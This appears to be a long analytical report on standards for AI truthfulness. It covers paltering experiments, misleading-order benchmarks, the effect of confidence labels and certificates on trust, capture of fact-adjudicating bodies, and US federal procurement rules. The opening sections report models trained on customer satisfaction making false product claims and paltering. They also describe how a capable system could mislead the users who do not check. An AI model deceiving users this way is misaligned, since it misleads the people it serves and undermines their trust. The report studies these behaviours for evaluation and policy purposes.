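Experiments provide evidence that training can make a model palter. Liang and colleagues define bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as speech produced without regard for the truth. Their main experiment used 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop called Marketplace. An AI assistant knows some or all of the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

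False claims became much more common after training. When Llama 3 8B had information that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed that the product had the feature 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When its information did not mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Its claims had become less closely tied to those beliefs, which suggests that it had mainly become less inclined to report what it knew, rather than confused about the products.

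An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then labelled four kinds of bullshit in the answers: paltering, unverified claims, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say") and empty rhetoric (flowery language without content). It also labelled answers to BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which AI assistants recommend products or give advice, and to a set of questions about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

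The first three columns of figures below show how much more frequent each kind of bullshit became after training, in per cent. The last two show how the value customers got from their choices changed when an answer contained that kind, with the other three kinds held constant. A negative figure means a worse choice.

| Kind of bullshit | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political questions | Effect before training | Effect after training |
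|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 | +0.11 | +0.08 |

After training, paltering was associated with the worst choices, much worse than those associated with unverified claims. This fits Collman's suspicion that misleading truths can do more damage than cruder methods. But the experimenters did not assign paltering at random, so the assistant may have paltered most when the products were already poor. The increase in paltering was also much smaller outside the shop.

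The labels are another weakness. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label the same kinds of text, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority's label 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always matched it when at least 80 per cent of the people agreed. The labels are therefore probably reliable in the clearest cases, but a regulator would struggle to enforce a ban on paltering when ordinary readers barely agree on what it is.

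Conflicts of interest had a similar effect without further training. When Liang and colleagues told models that they served both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four kinds became more common. For GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 9.7 per cent and unverified claims by 26.1 per cent. These results support Collman's premise that models with an incentive to mislead give misleading answers, at least for models that are now old.

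The idea that penalising false claims would shift the harm to paltering remains a plausible conjecture. None of this evidence tests it, because the training did not penalise false claims, and these increased along with paltering. A direct test would train two copies of a model to make sales, penalise one of them for false statements, and compare how often each palters and how good the customers' purchases are. The penalty would have helped, despite any extra paltering, if the penalised copy's customers chose better products than the other copy's customers, but would only have moved the harm if they chose equally bad ones.

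### True events in a false order

Checking claims one at a time can miss a misleading arrangement of true claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark to measure this. In one example, Mike's violence comes before a break-up and Amy's outing with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so Amy appears to have provoked the violence.

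The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, and software shuffled them. The model then wrote a smooth story that followed the shuffled order. At the easiest difficulty level, 80 to 90 per cent of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and at the hardest only 5 to 15 per cent were. Two people reviewed 200 of the stories and found that, at every level, at least 96 per cent changed the summary's meaning and at least 98 per cent kept the individual events intact.

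Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a misleading one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and FActScore scored the accurate summary higher 50.45 per cent of the time. The best existing method, which had GPT-4o-mini judge the whole text at once, reached 64.23 per cent.

Their own checker, DoveScore, verifies each event and then compares the order of events in the summary with the order in the source. If a story reports ten events correctly but puts half of all pairs in the wrong order, FActScore should give it 100 per cent and DoveScore 50. In practice, DoveScore reached only 65.25 per cent, and 57.87 per cent at the hardest level, because the language model that extracts and sorts the events makes mistakes.

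Models stronger than GPT-4o-mini might judge a whole text considerably better. FActScore's failure is harder to fix because it checks each claim separately, so even a perfect model would give these stories full marks.

MontageLie is weaker evidence against narrow truthfulness itself. The language model that wrote each story was told that every new event happened after the previous ones. A human adjudicator could reasonably decide that such a story falsely states the order of events, even if no single sentence does. The adjudicator would have no similar basis for finding a false statement when a chatbot omits a fund's risks. MontageLie also consists entirely of stories written in English by a language model, and it does not measure whether they mislead people.

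### Asking the system whether it misled you

Evans and colleagues propose that users deal with paltering by asking the system about it. A customer considering the investment fund could ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. If it would, the chatbot cannot say "no" without stating a falsehood, and a refusal would look suspicious. They call this truthfulness amplification because it relies on a system's reliability on questions evaluators can check, and uses the answers to learn about matters they cannot check directly.

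The method works poorly for questions about a system's motives, such as whether it chose a statement to persuade the user, because evaluators usually can't verify the answer. Evans and colleagues therefore imagine an independent firm, the "AI Auditors", that publishes rulings on whether conversations were misleading. A user could ask the system whether the firm would judge the last three minutes of their conversation misleading. Once the firm had a well-established record, one answer would be clearly true and the other negligently false. This works only if systems can and will answer such questions, and if users distrust any system that refuses.

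Collman accepts that such questions help a standard cover more misleading statements but doubts that they are enough, because many users will not ask them when they need to. Even occasional detection could deter developers if the penalties were high enough, but a system that knows its users well could mislead mainly those who never ask. A standard cannot require a system to avoid misleading users it lacks detailed knowledge of, because the system could not do so reliably. But a capable system that has this knowledge can avoid being caught.

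Users also need to know what to ask about. In one of Collman's examples, a system describes Steve as the kind of guy who would wear slippers to a baseball game. Checking whether Steve has ever done so wouldn't show whether the remark was misleading, because it changes many of a user's guesses about Steve, making some more accurate and others less so. A user misled about Steve's reliability at work would have to ask about that specifically to find out, and so would already have to realise that it mattered. The user could instead ask whether the system had misled them in ways they would object to, but the system would have to know the user well to answer, which brings back the dilemma.

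Collman sees more promise in having specialists ask these questions during certification, since they could look for failures on behalf of everyone else. But the certifier would have to decide which false impressions matter for every kind of user and situation. He concludes that a standard strong enough to prevent manipulation would be at least as hard to achieve as intent alignment, the unsolved problem of making an AI system try to do what its user wants.

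Neither side has tested how well such questioning works, but the shop experiment suggests that it can expose paltering only if the system already avoids direct lies. After training, Llama 3 8B made false claims about missing features in two thirds of cases, so there would be little point in asking it whether it had just misled someone. A ban on explicit falsehoods therefore has some value even if it also encourages paltering.

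## How scores and labels change users' trust

A standard can make a system more truthful and still leave its users worse off, if they respond to the better score by checking fewer answers.

### When fewer errors cause more harm

A simple model of this risk multiplies three quantities:

expected harm per answer = error rate × share of answers used unchecked × cost of an error

Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its users know it is unreliable, so they act on only 15 per cent of its answers without checking. If each error that a user acts on without checking does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 per answer. The developer then cuts the error rate to 2 per cent and displays a certificate, and users start to act on 90 per cent of its answers without checking. The expected harm rises by 20 per cent, to 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 per answer, even though the system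 makes only a fifth as many errors.

In this example the error rate fell by a factor of five, so harm rises once unchecked use grows more than fivefold, from 15 per cent to above 75 per cent. The figures are invented, and a jump to 90 per cent is extreme. A rise to less than 75 per cent would leave users better off.

The formula also leaves out the time users spend checking. Suppose a check costs $1 of the user's time and catches every error. The table shows the average cost per answer, counting both errors and checks.

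| Cost of an error | 10% errors, 15% used unchecked | 2% errors, 90% used unchecked | 2% errors, every answer checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $1.30 | $0.64 | $1.00 |
| $100 | $2.35 | $1.90 | $1.00 |
| $1,000 | $15.85 | $18.10 | $1.00 |

After the change, users lose more to errors than before, but the time they save outweighs that loss as long as an error costs less than $250. With a 2 per cent error rate, though, they should skip the check only when an error would cost less than $50, because above that the expected loss from an unchecked answer exceeds $1. A certificate could lead people to relax their checking of drug doses as much as their checking of recipes.

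An average error rate adds to this danger because the rate can be much higher in some subjects. If the system gets 2 per cent of questions wrong overall but still gets 10 per cent of drug doses wrong, a user who now accepts 90 per cent of doses unchecked faces an expected harm of 0.09 per answer, six times the original figure. The large differences between subjects on HalluHard suggest that such gaps are common.

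### Too much trust or too little

People who distrust AI systems rarely base important decisions on an unverified answer, so a falsehood does limited damage. If a truthfulness standard earns their trust, the occasional falsehood that gets through could do much more damage. Evans and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

They reply that total harm may still fall, since frequent small harms can outweigh rare large ones. Suppose a standard prevents 1,000 errors that would have cost $50 each, but the extra trust leads to two errors that cost $20,000 each. Harm falls by $10,000. With three such errors, it would rise by $10,000. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has the data to tell which case is more realistic, and large losses are hard to estimate because they are rare.

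They also reply that high-stakes uses call for extra precautions, such as corroboration or stricter safety requirements, whatever the standard requires. That works where an institution such as a hospital can impose the precautions, but a person asking a chatbot at home has to recognise for themselves that the stakes are high.

Evans and colleagues also point out that distrust has a downside. People who cannot tell an AI system's true statements from its false ones can protect themselves only by disbelieving both, so they lose the benefit of the true ones.

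Collman accepts that people can trust AI systems too little, but he worries much more about too much trust. He expects too little trust to correct itself, because a company that refuses to use a reliable system gives up large economic benefits for little gain and will come under pressure to change. Excess trust can last. He thinks an AI system that steals someone's resources is less dangerous than one that helps that person gain more while increasingly influencing how they use them. He would rather err toward too little trust because people can recover from it more easily. He worries most about cases where a certificate increases users' trust in the selective truths that the standard does not cover.

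The argument about lasting influence mainly concerns capable systems with an incentive to manipulate. Users will lose some trust in an ordinary chatbot when they discover its mistakes. Jake Moffatt found out that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong because the airline refused his claim. But someone who gets a slightly wrong account of a medical guideline may never find out, and so keep trusting the chatbot too much.

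### Stated accuracy and reliance

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether a published score changes behaviour. They recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their dates again, and could change each answer after seeing a machine learning model's prediction.

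The researchers told some people that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate on earlier data, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in reliance came from the stated number. People who were told 90 or 95 per cent switched to the model's prediction more often than people who were told 60 or 70 per cent or given no figure. The effect was clear but modest, with stated accuracy accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people switched after disagreeing with the model. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

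Halfway through, everyone saw on a screen that the model had been right 80 per cent of the time so far. The original number then had less influence, but still explained about 1.4 per cent of the variation.

Yin and colleagues then varied the model's actual performance. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent. It no longer had a detectable effect once people had learned that the model was right only 55 per cent of the time. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent, and it still had an effect after people saw the same 55 per cent result. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the two stated accuracies were further apart.

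Experience therefore weakens the influence of a misleading score, but these participants had unusually good information about the model's mistakes because the experimenters counted them. Chatbot users get no such count, so their situation is closer to the first half of the experiment, where the stated number had its largest effect.

### Choosing between systems

Scores can also help people choose a better system, a benefit that the harm formula leaves out. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which some AI systems were good and others were "lemons", economists' term for products with hidden defects. Participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten systems.

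Without information about quality, people delegated to AI systems too rarely when few of the systems were low-quality and too often when many were. They learned little from one round to the next. When they could see each system's accuracy score, they delegated about as often as before but chose better systems. The improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of low-quality systems, although it shrank when most systems were low-quality.

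The accuracy score was an imperfect guide, because each system also had a data quality score that showed how well it would generalise. One group saw both scores in a market full of bad systems. They avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They lost about 20 per cent compared with delegating everything.

Participants with full information still trusted good systems too little, so the problem Collman plays down is real, at least in the short run. The experiment does not test his claim that distrust corrects itself over time, because it lasted only ten rounds and had no competitors to punish excessive caution.

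It is also the best evidence here that an imperfect score can help users. But the market was simulated, and no developer had trained a system to raise its score, as a release threshold would encourage developers to do.

### Confidence labels on chatbot answers

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested something closer to a truthfulness label. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI chatbots, a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice daily instead of 100.

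Some of the screenshots had no indicator. Others had icons for the answer's sources, or a sign of high or low confidence. The confidence signs included short labels, speech bubbles, percentages (85% or 30%) and sentences such as "Plant experts agree".

Among people who saw a confidence sign, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the confidence level shown affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues found no interaction between confidence level and correctness, so a sign of high confidence seems to have made wrong answers more believable about as much as it did right ones.

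A difference of 0.15 is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one. This is reassuring compared with the hypothetical jump from 15 to 90 per cent, since no single label changed people's opinions nearly that much. It is less reassuring that people rated wrong answers well above the midpoint of the scale whatever the label, which suggests that they were persuaded mostly by the fluent writing.

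Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct, after which the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. Among those who had seen a confidence sign, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. People who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average than those who had seen low confidence.

The participants judged a single screenshot and had nothing at stake. They gave opinions and did not decide whether to check an answer, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate the "share used unchecked" in the harm formula. It also cannot show how people respond to seeing the same reassuring label every day for a year.

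### What users take a label to mean

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took "85% confident" to mean the answer had an 85 per cent chance of being right. Others thought that 85 per cent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 per cent of it came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

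One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already "double-checked", and concluded that she did not need to. Had she read the label as a probability, the remaining 15 per cent chance of error would have given her a reason to check important answers. Eight interviews are too few to show how common her reading is, but a standard that tests labels only for statistical accuracy would miss this problem.

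In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues described a gap between how reliable language models' answers are and how reliable users think they are. An accurate confidence label could narrow this gap, but only for users who interpret it correctly.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that about 95 per cent said they verified answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. They most often checked by looking up more information online, and asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. About 39 per cent said an important subject prompted them to check. Survey answers probably overstate how often people check, since checking is seen as the responsible thing to do.

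Bad experiences don't reliably make people more careful either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations and probably lost it when the survey showed them an example. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because some people had expected errors all along. One participant still trusted the system highly because its answers were usually very good.

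### Certificates and seals

A certificate differs from a score because users have to trust the organisation that issued it. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others in Switzerland. Survey participants chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it. After learning about a certification label, they rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned it, and both ratings rose.

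The label was the existing Swiss Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria require, for example, that the provider safeguard the continuity of the service. None of the four categories covers whether a system's answers are true. One interviewee noticed this and suggested adding a criterion for how often the AI had been right. A medical system could therefore gain trust from a label whose criteria don't cover the accuracy of its diagnoses.

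The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the same people gave both sets of ratings and the label was the only new information the second time, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property, even though they understood these seals least.

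*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the strongest kind of assurance, a mathematical proof, increases trust in an automated financial adviser. In the study, 520 people imagined investing inherited money through an adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser: one received no information about its quality, one read that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased, and one read that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their investment preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. Trust hardly differed between the groups. Learning afterwards whether the investment had succeeded affected trust much more, although success can depend on luck as well as the adviser's quality.

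Tausch and colleagues mention the "trust tipping point" as a possible explanation for such weak effects. On this account, a label raises trust in a system that people regard as untrustworthy, but adds nothing once their trust has passed a certain level. If this is right, a truthfulness certificate would do little to raise trust in a famous chatbot and much more to raise trust in an unknown one. Users also have the least experience with the unknown chatbot, so they would have less reason to doubt a faulty certificate.

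The mixed results weaken the arguments both for and against certification. If people ignore certificates, misplaced trust is a smaller danger than critics fear, but certificates also do less to help people find truthful systems. Institutions may respond more strongly than individuals. For example, a hospital might drop a manual check because its software is certified, but none of these experiments studied such decisions.

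### Claims that outrun the test

Marketing can turn a narrow test result into a much broader claim. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65 per cent. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but some developers present it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning. To support that, they would need more evidence, such as a correlation between GPQA scores and results in real graduate examinations.

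The same can happen with claims about truthfulness. Companies sold legal research tools as free of hallucinations, but Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University found that the tools still hallucinated. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which makes AI software for hospitals, over the hallucination rate the company had stated for its products.

Users who are promised no hallucinations have no reason to check the answers. If lawyers accept every answer from a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 0.05 per answer. That is more than three times the expected harm from the openly unreliable system in the first example, even though that system was wrong twice as often.

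A promise of "hallucination-free citations" may be true in a narrow sense and still mislead, because buyers will probably assume that the content is reliable too. A legal tool whose links all lead to real cases can misdescribe what the courts decided. On HalluHard's research questions, unsupported content was far more common than faulty references.

Buyers can at least compare a stated error rate with the evidence for it. Supporting a very low rate takes thousands of error-free test answers, so a buyer can ask how many answers the company tested, who checked them and whether they resembled the buyer's own cases. Stanford HAI would require developers to explain which claims their tests support, and why, before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare. This would make a claim like "hallucination-free" much harder to defend, though it would not remove every error.

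### Warnings as an alternative

Developers can instead warn users that a system makes mistakes, which costs little and does not require anyone to measure truthfulness. Italy's competition authority has taken action over how clearly an AI company told users about hallucinations, so adequate warnings may become a legal requirement in some places.

A general notice applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Suppose a user receives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and has time to check 20. With only a general notice, the user has to choose at random and will catch two errors on average. If the system flags 20 answers that include six of the errors, the user can catch six.

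But flags also change how people treat the answers without them. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. A chatbot that flags its doubtful answers could have the same effect. Suppose the user in this example used to check 85 of the 100 answers, catching 8.5 errors on average, and now checks only the 20 with flags, catching six. The user does 65 fewer checks but misses 2.5 more errors. That is a good trade if a missed error causes less trouble than 26 checks would, but a bad one if the answers are about drug doses.

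Experiments on labels that disclose AI authorship suggest that people may not respond to a warning as its designers intended. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes a survey experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which the label did not stop people from believing the messages. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that, in an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang with 433 participants, the labels lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones. Both experiments are only indirect evidence about hallucination notices, because the labels disclose who wrote a text and do not warn that it may be false.

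Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Mistaken warnings can also undermine users' trust in the whole scheme. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, found that users' trust in the labels was fragile once some images were mislabelled.

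A warning is more useful if it also makes checking easier. Warren's interviewees wanted to see the passage that supported each claim, because a link alone left them to do most of the checking. One said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush. Several said chatbots had given them links to pages that did not exist, so somebody has to verify the sources too.

Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence labels should err on the cautious side. The people they interviewed found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, whereas high confidence in a wrong answer would discourage some of them from using the system again. High confidence makes answers seem more accurate until a user discovers a mistake, and many users never do, so a developer may still prefer to display it.

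## Who decides what counts as true

Every measure of truthfulness relies on some authority for the right answers. TruthfulQA relies on the people who created its answer key, FActScore relies on Wikipedia, and training on human feedback relies on the people who rate the answers. An authority's mistakes make scores misleading even when only researchers use the measure, and they also affect what AI systems tell the public when buyers or governments require a pass.

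Some mistakes come from ignorance or outdated answer keys, and others occur because somebody wants a particular answer. Evans and colleagues note that powerful groups often try to influence verdicts on questions where the evidence is ambiguous, such as the effects of minimum wages. These groups may also do so where the evidence is clear, as with evolution and intelligent design.

### How early errors persist

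Evans and colleagues think the most damaging standards would stop people from questioning and correcting accepted views. Such a standard could result from incompetence, political pressure, capture by a group with other aims, or the gradual hardening of an official view.

These causes can combine. Suppose a government appoints sympathetic judges to a truth-adjudication body, and they wrongly rule that a pesticide is harmless. Developers train their systems to agree. Five years later, impartial judges take over, but they defer to the earlier ruling, or check new systems with the help of an approved one that marks "the pesticide is harmful" as false. Either way, the error survives even though none of the new judges is biased.

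A truthfulness standard for AI systems leaves people free to say what they like, which limits the harm. But Evans and colleagues worry that the restrictions could spread to human speech. People might be pressured to have a certified AI assistant vouch for everything they say, and anyone whose assistant refused would look like a liar.

Collman objects to treating capture as an accident that might happen to a well-designed standard. Control over what AI systems may say has great economic, political and military value, so he expects powerful groups to compete for it and usually win. In his view, even a successful standard has been captured, but by a process its supporters like. He accepts that there may be principled reasons to prefer one process to another, but other groups may not share those principles.

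### Popular false beliefs

An authority can also err without pressure from a powerful group. Collman describes "cherished illusions", false beliefs that almost everyone holds and strongly wants to keep. Suppose 95 per cent of people hold such a belief and find the alternative horrible to contemplate. Suppose also that nearly all AI systems repeat it, but one company's system correctly denies it. Collman doubts that the company would defend its system against a public outcry. He expects companies and standards committees to start avoiding very unpopular claims. The loss of accuracy would not appear in the official record, because the committees define what counts as true.

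The error then spreads if systems also have to be consistent. Suppose a country's people are attached to a traditional remedy that does not work, and the standard requires AI systems to say that it does. A user asks what the clinical trials found. If the system reports that the remedy did no better than a placebo, it implies that the official answer is false. To stay consistent, it has to misreport the trials or argue that they were badly run. If the same methods have shown that other drugs work, it has to invent a reason to trust those results but not the results for the remedy.

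A committee could instead exempt the belief from the consistency requirement. Collman thinks people would reject this too, because the committee would be tacitly admitting that the belief is false. He can't say how far the distortion would spread, and he gives no real-world example.

TruthfulQA is a partial counterexample, since developers have trained models to contradict the popular misconceptions in it. But few people would be distressed to learn that breaking a mirror does not bring seven years of bad luck. Collman's argument applies to a smaller set of beliefs, and nobody can list them reliably, because anyone who tries will have illusions of their own.

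### The discretion of fact-checkers

An adjudicator of AI statements would do work similar to that of existing fact-checking organisations. One reader of the proposal by Evans and colleagues objected that fact-checkers have wide discretion over which claims to check, which experts to consult and how literally to read a statement.

A fact-checker's choice of statements can bias the result even when every verdict is correct. Suppose two AI systems each make 1,000 statements, of which 20 are false, and a fact-checker examines 20 statements from each system. If ten of those from the first system are false but only one from the second is, the published error rates will be 50 and 5 per cent, although the true rate is 2 per cent for both. Choosing the statements at random would prevent this, but it requires access to complete records of the systems' statements.

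Even when claims are selected at random, someone must still decide how literally to read them. The same reader compared two verdicts by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Donald Trump had said that there were no guns "whatsoever" at an event, and Joe Biden had said that vaccinated people "cannot" spread the coronavirus. Each claim had exceptions. The reader said PolitiFact took Trump's claim literally and called it false, but read Biden's loosely and treated it as an exaggeration.

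One defender of the proposal replied that more precise rules could reduce such bias. He would penalise Trump's statement a little more heavily, because "whatsoever" emphasises the literal meaning. The critic answered that "cannot" is the stronger claim, because it denies that something is possible, not just that it happened. Both were trying to be precise, but they disagreed about which statement was worse.

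Evans and colleagues propose a method for scoring ambiguous statements. Evaluators estimate how likely listeners are to understand a statement in each possible way, score the accuracy of each reading, and average the scores, weighted by likelihood. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. If evaluators think 90 per cent of listeners would understand "tallest", the statement scores 0.9. If they think only 60 per cent would, it scores 0.6 and would fail a threshold of 0.75. Somebody still has to estimate how listeners will understand the statement, although the method makes that estimate visible and a survey of listeners could test it.

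Scoring formulas involve similar choices. A draft scheme that Evans and colleagues left out of their paper raised each statement's falsity to the fourth power, so that one clear falsehood would count for more than several doubtful claims. If one system makes a single definitely false statement and another makes 40 statements that are each 75 per cent true, adding up the falsity gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 40 × 0.25 = 10, where higher is worse. With the fourth power, the first still scores 1, but the second scores only 40 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.16. The exponent therefore determines which system looks more truthful, and the person who described the scheme called four a best guess.

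Supporters of the proposal also argue that an institution should be judged by comparing its whole record with the alternatives, not by a few bad verdicts, and that many of the falsehoods AI systems state concern uncontroversial matters. This is a good argument for letting an institution judge claims about drug doses or airline refunds, but it is much less reassuring about political claims, where the institution's discretion matters most.

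### Truth-seeking in US federal purchasing

The US government has made truthfulness a condition for the AI models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Its premise is that AI models can produce less accurate output when developers build ideological biases or social agendas into them. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

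Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

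The law firm Akin sets out the timetable in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Akin, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. OMB issued the guidance, memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

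The requirements cover any language model that an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. National security systems are exempt, as are free open-source models and AI tools that a contractor uses for its own administration. New contracts must include the two principles. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest.

For every purchase, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

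- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a document describing how the developer built and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Model cards often include benchmark scores, but OMB does not require any particular score. An agency that wants more assurance may also request results from tests of bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. It can ask how the developer instructs the model to respond when information is contradictory, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

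Agencies should make these requirements material to the contract, meaning important enough to affect eligibility and payment. They can then terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

Agencies must let their staff report untruthful answers, but OMB does not explain how an agency should decide whether a reported answer was false. This hardly matters for a wrong date, but the official who decides has considerable power when the answer is a disputed claim about climate policy or crime.

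### How the Department of Energy applies the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a clause for them to insert into contracts. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it excludes management and operating contracts, the kind under which contractors run the national laboratories, because the department has not yet decided how the policy should apply to research.

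The clause defines truth-seeking less strictly than the order does. A system has to be "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor promises that it used reasonably designed processes to achieve this, such as curated data, appropriate benchmarks and safeguards against hallucination. It does not promise that every answer will be true, which is a sensible concession because no vendor could honestly do so.

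Contractors do much of the checking themselves. They must verify once a year, or as often as the government specifies, that a system still follows the principles, and give the department a summary of the results on request. They must also document where the system is less reliable and warn users about it. If the government notifies a contractor of repeated inaccurate or misleading answers, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense.

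The department decides whether a contractor has failed to comply, but it must decide reasonably. If it finds a failure, it must give the contractor time to correct the problem. If the contractor does not correct it, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or seek to terminate the contract.

Withholding payment may be a weak threat. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) cites an official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, as saying that the government can license leading language models for $1 or less. A vendor that charges $1 has little revenue to lose on the contract, but a bad performance record could cost it much larger sales later.

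### No government-wide score for truth-seeking

Neither document sets a numerical test of truth-seeking. The Department of Energy tells its staff to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" when they invite bids, but specifies no numbers or benchmark. Individual contracts may therefore contain pass marks, which may differ between them.

Outside observers read the guidance as mainly a demand for information. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, both describe its requirements as transparency requirements. Researchers have proposed ways to measure truth-seeking, but these are not official tests. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* suggests looking for specific failures, such as a model's tendency to update towards what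 it already believes. One AI judge in that work scored answers to difficult conceptual questions, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595. That correlation is useful for research but too weak for deciding who wins a contract.

Without an official score, developers have no single number to train for, so the distortions that come from optimising for a benchmark are less likely. But a vendor cannot know what an official will consider untruthful. Its safest response may be to avoid answers that the current administration would dislike, even true ones, which would be a form of censorship even without an official order.

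The second principle, neutrality, makes this harder. Suppose a political party insists that a vaccine causes a disease, and good studies have found no link. A truthful answer would disadvantage the party's view, but the Department of Energy clause prohibits default answers that disadvantage any viewpoint. The department does not state which principle takes priority. Many purchases will never raise this problem. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

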